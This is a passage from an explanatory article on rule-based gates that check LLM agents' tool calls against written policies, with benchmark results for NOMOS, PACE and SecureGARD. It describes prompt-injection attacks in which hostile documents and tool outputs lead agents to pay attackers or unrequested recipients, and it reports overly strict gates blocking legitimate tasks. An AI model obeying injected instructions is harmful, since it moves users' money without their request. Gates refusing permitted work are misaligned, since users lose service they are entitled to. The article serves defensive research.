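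To measure what the checks contribute, the researchers switched them all off for a separate set of candidates. Without them, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates read an argument that the tool lacks, and one rule would have refused every call because it required authentication for all 14 airline tools.

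The compiler tests each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. One might block tool A until tool B has run, while the other blocks B until A has run.

### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. During development, the researchers used a telephone company's policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed because it uses a real tool and a condition that a program can test.

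NOMOS looks for such rules by replaying conversations that were recorded without a gate and in which the agent completed its task. It runs each recorded tool call through the new rules and counts how often each rule would have refused calls to each tool. The payment-request rule refused 47 of 49 calls, above the 90% threshold for a warning. The same condition also applied to the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. A developer should therefore remove the rule for payment requests and keep it for line reactivation.

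The replay gave no warnings about the airline rules, but one of the rules was partly wrong. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights, and the model applied this ban to every use of the tool for changing flights. Customers also need that tool to move to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. In the successful conversations, the rule would have refused 15 such cabin changes, at least four of them wrongly.

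An experiment with FORGE, the system that checks calls against Datalog rules, shows another weakness of this method. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy five times and revise each version until it agreed with an LLM judge on every recorded decision. They then tested each version on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. The agent completed between 67% and 100% of the attempts, depending on the version, and all of them with rules written by hand.

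Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated rules blocked a permitted cancellation. The main mistake was requiring a covered reason for every cancellation, not just for those that depend on travel insurance. The recorded conversations could not reveal this because all three cancellations in them broke the policy, so even a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions on them. An airline that replays old conversations should therefore include permitted examples of every action.

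### Counting violations against a reference

Yu, Kim and Choi ran the agent with and without the compiled rules and counted violations among the calls that change the database. They identified violations using rules they had written by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because a gate judged by its own rules would look nearly perfect.

| | Airline, without and with gate | Retail, without and with gate |
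|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke a rule | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% → 2.6% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

The second row is there because the policy is ambiguous. It requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing the database, but it isn't clear whether a customer who agrees to three announced changes has to confirm each one. The gate reduces violations under either reading, though by much less under the second. The airline agent also made 116 changes with the gate, instead of 353. It still completed at least as many tasks, so it was not just refusing to act. The rise in airline tasks completed in a single attempt could be chance, but the rise in tasks completed in every one of two, three or four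 attempts is statistically significant.

The handwritten rules also have gaps. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 of the calls, then used the transcripts to resolve most of the disagreements. Claude was often wrong, but its review exposed two retail clauses that the handwritten rules did not cover properly, one on refunds to a card other than the original and one on exchanging an item for itself. Correcting the handwritten rules raised the violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled rules lacked both clauses too.

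The airline reference also contains the compiled rules' mistake about cabin changes. It therefore counted ten permitted or failed cabin changes as violations, and we can't use it to detect that the gate was wrong to block such changes. Without those ten, the airline's violation rate before the gate would be 63.5%. The same problem arises with any misreading that a reference shares with the rules it is used to check. The violation rate also covers only encoded clauses.

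### Why a planted claim can pass

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose the refund agent opens a document attached to a message about K7, and the document names a bank account, b9, for the refund. The model extracts payoutAccount(K7, b9). The types are right because K7 is a booking and b9 is an account. If the airline has no other account on record for K7, the fact is also consistent with the airline's records. Neither check shows whether the account belongs to the customer or to an attacker.

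The rules therefore have to take account of provenance, meaning who supplied a piece of information and through what channel. The airline could add a rule about the account z that receives the money:

MayPayOut(x) ∧ (NamedByCustomer(x, z) ∨ OnRecord(x, z)) → MayPayTo(x, z)

The agent may now pay only into an account the customer named in the conversation or one the airline already has on record for the booking. An account that appears only in an attachment meets neither condition. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives a general reason for tracking individual arguments this way: a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source.

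Such a rule is useless if the model itself can assert that the customer specified b9. NOMOS therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's statements. If the model claims that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores the claim, because the model may be repeating something from a hostile document. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to permissions. It derives the agent's permissions only from the authenticated user's request, so no text that the model writes can create or widen them. It also records the origin of each argument of a call separately.

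A tool can also work correctly and still return untrustworthy data, as when an email reader returns a message written by a thief. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a trusted tool's output should be trusted no more than the least trusted data the tool has read. NOMOS is less strict and trusts the structured fields in tool results, such as the payees in a list of past transactions. Yu, Kim and Choi acknowledge that such a list is only as reliable as the process that adds names to it, and recommend extra conditions, such as explicit user confirmation.

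### Banking under attack

AgentDojo is a public test of prompt injection in which an agent works in a simulated bank, chat service, travel agency or office, and some of what its tools return contains hostile instructions. It has no written policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a one-page policy for each setting. The compiler turned the one for the bank into three rules:

- The agent may send money only to a recipient whom the account holder has named or who already appears in the account's history.
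- A new password has to come from the account holder.
- The agent may not make a change that the account holder has not requested.

The researchers combined 16 ordinary tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination twice, for 288 runs. The table compares the gate with other defences on the same tasks. In Progent, a language model writes new permissions for each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
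|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| Allowing only some tools for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The gate did not make the agent harder to deceive. In 122 of the 288 runs, the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or password, and the gate blocked every one. In a further 144 runs, the researchers used attacks aimed at these particular rules, and none succeeded. No attack succeeded in 140 runs with a different agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, under the same rules either. But the researchers knew the benchmark when they wrote the rules, and they designed the targeted attacks themselves, so independent attackers might do better.

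When there was no attack, the agent completed 8.3 percentage points fewer tasks with the gate than without it. That difference could be chance, since there were only 16 different tasks, but the gate clearly caused some of the failures. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses the payment because the number didn't come from the user, which is also why it refuses payments to an attacker.

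### Compliance without correctness

In eight of the 288 runs, hostile instructions led the agent to pay someone already in the account's history, for a total of $710. These payments don't count as successful attacks because no money reached the attacker, but the account holder had not asked for them. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and the payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 sent during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

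The gate applied its rules correctly every time. It allowed the payments because the recipient was known, and *NOMOS* describes them as permitted by the policy. That description seems too generous, because the written policy also forbids changes that the account holder has not requested. The gate has a rule for this clause, but the rule counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. The payments therefore comply with the formal rules but arguably break the policy, and they are wrong for the account holder in any case. The researchers suggest requiring a request for the particular payment, but they have not tested such a rule.

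Signed approvals make provenance stricter, but they have a similar limit, because a properly signed approval can still be false. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gates that allow an action only if the right people or services have signed an approval for it. When the signatures were invalid, two of four models still requested the action in more than half of the trials, and the gate blocked every request.

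Zhu and colleagues measure how hard such an approval is to obtain by the size of the smallest group of signers that can authorise the action. An attacker must compromise one manager if that manager alone can approve a refund, or two if the airline requires any two of three. This assumes that nobody can forge or share a signature and that honest managers don't sign false claims. In a test with one model, Llama 4 Maverick, false claims never led to the action when the attacker controlled too few signers, and always did when the attacker controlled enough. The gate can verify who approved a refund, but it needs a separate check, such as one against the flight records, to establish that the airline cancelled the flight.

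### What strict provenance costs

The rule that blocks an attacker's account number also blocks any legitimate one that the agent finds by reading, so how much it disrupts legitimate work depends on how often users rely on the agent to find information. The table shows the results for NOMOS in all four AgentDojo settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with gate |
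|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Chat service | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

People usually tell a bank whom to pay, but in the chat service they often ask for something like a summary of an article a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link the user never named, and the gate blocks that action.

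The chat agent was more useful earlier partly because its rules were defective. In one version, some prohibitions checked a "recipient" argument that the tools didn't have, so those prohibitions never blocked anything and 15 of 105 attacks got through. The repaired rules stopped all of the attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

More precise rules can recover some of the lost usefulness. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The stricter set forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more precise set checks where each of the action's arguments came from. Both cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.3% or less, not counting attempts that the gate blocked. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks with the stricter rules and 62.5% with the more precise ones, compared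 with 83.7% without a gate.

Some of their rules also let the agent act on things it finds by reading, when the request gives a criterion that a program can test. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it, a program can work out which file that is from the list of files and allow only that deletion. The remaining successful attacks all needed only a sentence in the agent's reply, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and a gate on tool calls doesn't check replies.

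PACE seems to reduce task completion less. Li and colleagues report that, across eight benchmarks, an agent using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than one without defences. PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of successful attacks in 76 of 79 comparisons. However, the mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one they tested. The tested version can restore some calls that the stricter one would block, so its results don't show how much the stricter version would reduce task completion.

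### Keeping authority apart from knowledge

If a language model can revise an ontology, a bad revision might give an agent more power than its user intended. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the agent's authority from its knowledge. Authority is a fixed boundary that depends on the user's request, what each tool can do and where the arguments came from. Knowledge is an ontology of actions, with axioms about what each action requires and changes. A model can propose new axioms, but they can't extend the boundary.

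For each proposed call, the system returns one of three verdicts:

- *Forbidden* means that the call crosses the boundary.
- *Waiting* means that the call is within the boundary but a required fact is missing. The agent may look for that fact, and the system checks the search like any other action.
- *Ready* means that the call is within the boundary and all the required facts are present.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email contains an address for her, labeled as verified. One axiom requires a verified recipient before the agent sends a file. The email can't establish that the recipient is verified, because only successful actions and structured tool results can, so the call has to wait. Another axiom identifies the contact list as a place to verify addresses. The agent looks Dora up there and finds a different address, so the system forbids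 the original call.

Before any testing, GPT-4o proposed new axioms based on summaries of recorded training runs. The researchers accepted an axiom only if several independent tasks supported it and it was consistent with the ontology, preserved a set of protected conclusions, and did not conflict with separate validation runs. They added 24 axioms and then froze the ontology. The table shows the results on the prompt injection benchmarks AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn.

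| Agent model and benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with SecureGARD | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASB | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% |
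| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% |

No attack succeeded in any of these tests, but models often completed fewer ordinary tasks with the defence. On AgentDyn, the newer Qwen model resisted nearly all attacks without SecureGARD, and completed little more than a third as many ordinary tasks with it. The AgentDojo results seem to include tasks the axioms came from, because the test covers all 97 ordinary tasks and the researchers had assigned 40% of the tasks to training. The other two benchmarks are a fairer test of the axioms. On ASB, the 24 new axioms reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 4.3% to zero.

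On AgentDojo, most of the protection came from parts of the system other than the ontology. One part cleans tool results before the agent reads them, and it changed something in 421 of the 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the ontology's reasoning about facts, successful attacks rose only to 0.21%, or one run. Switching off the fixed rule that ties every change to the user's request raised them to 1.7%. The ontology's descriptions of actions mattered more for usefulness. Without them, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 34 percentage points.

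The agent still took an action that served the attacker's aim in 26 of the 477 runs, although none achieved the whole aim. As with the diverted bank payments, an agent can do things its user would object to even when the attackers' success rate is zero. An airline that tests its refund agent this way should also count every payment that no customer requested, whoever received the money.
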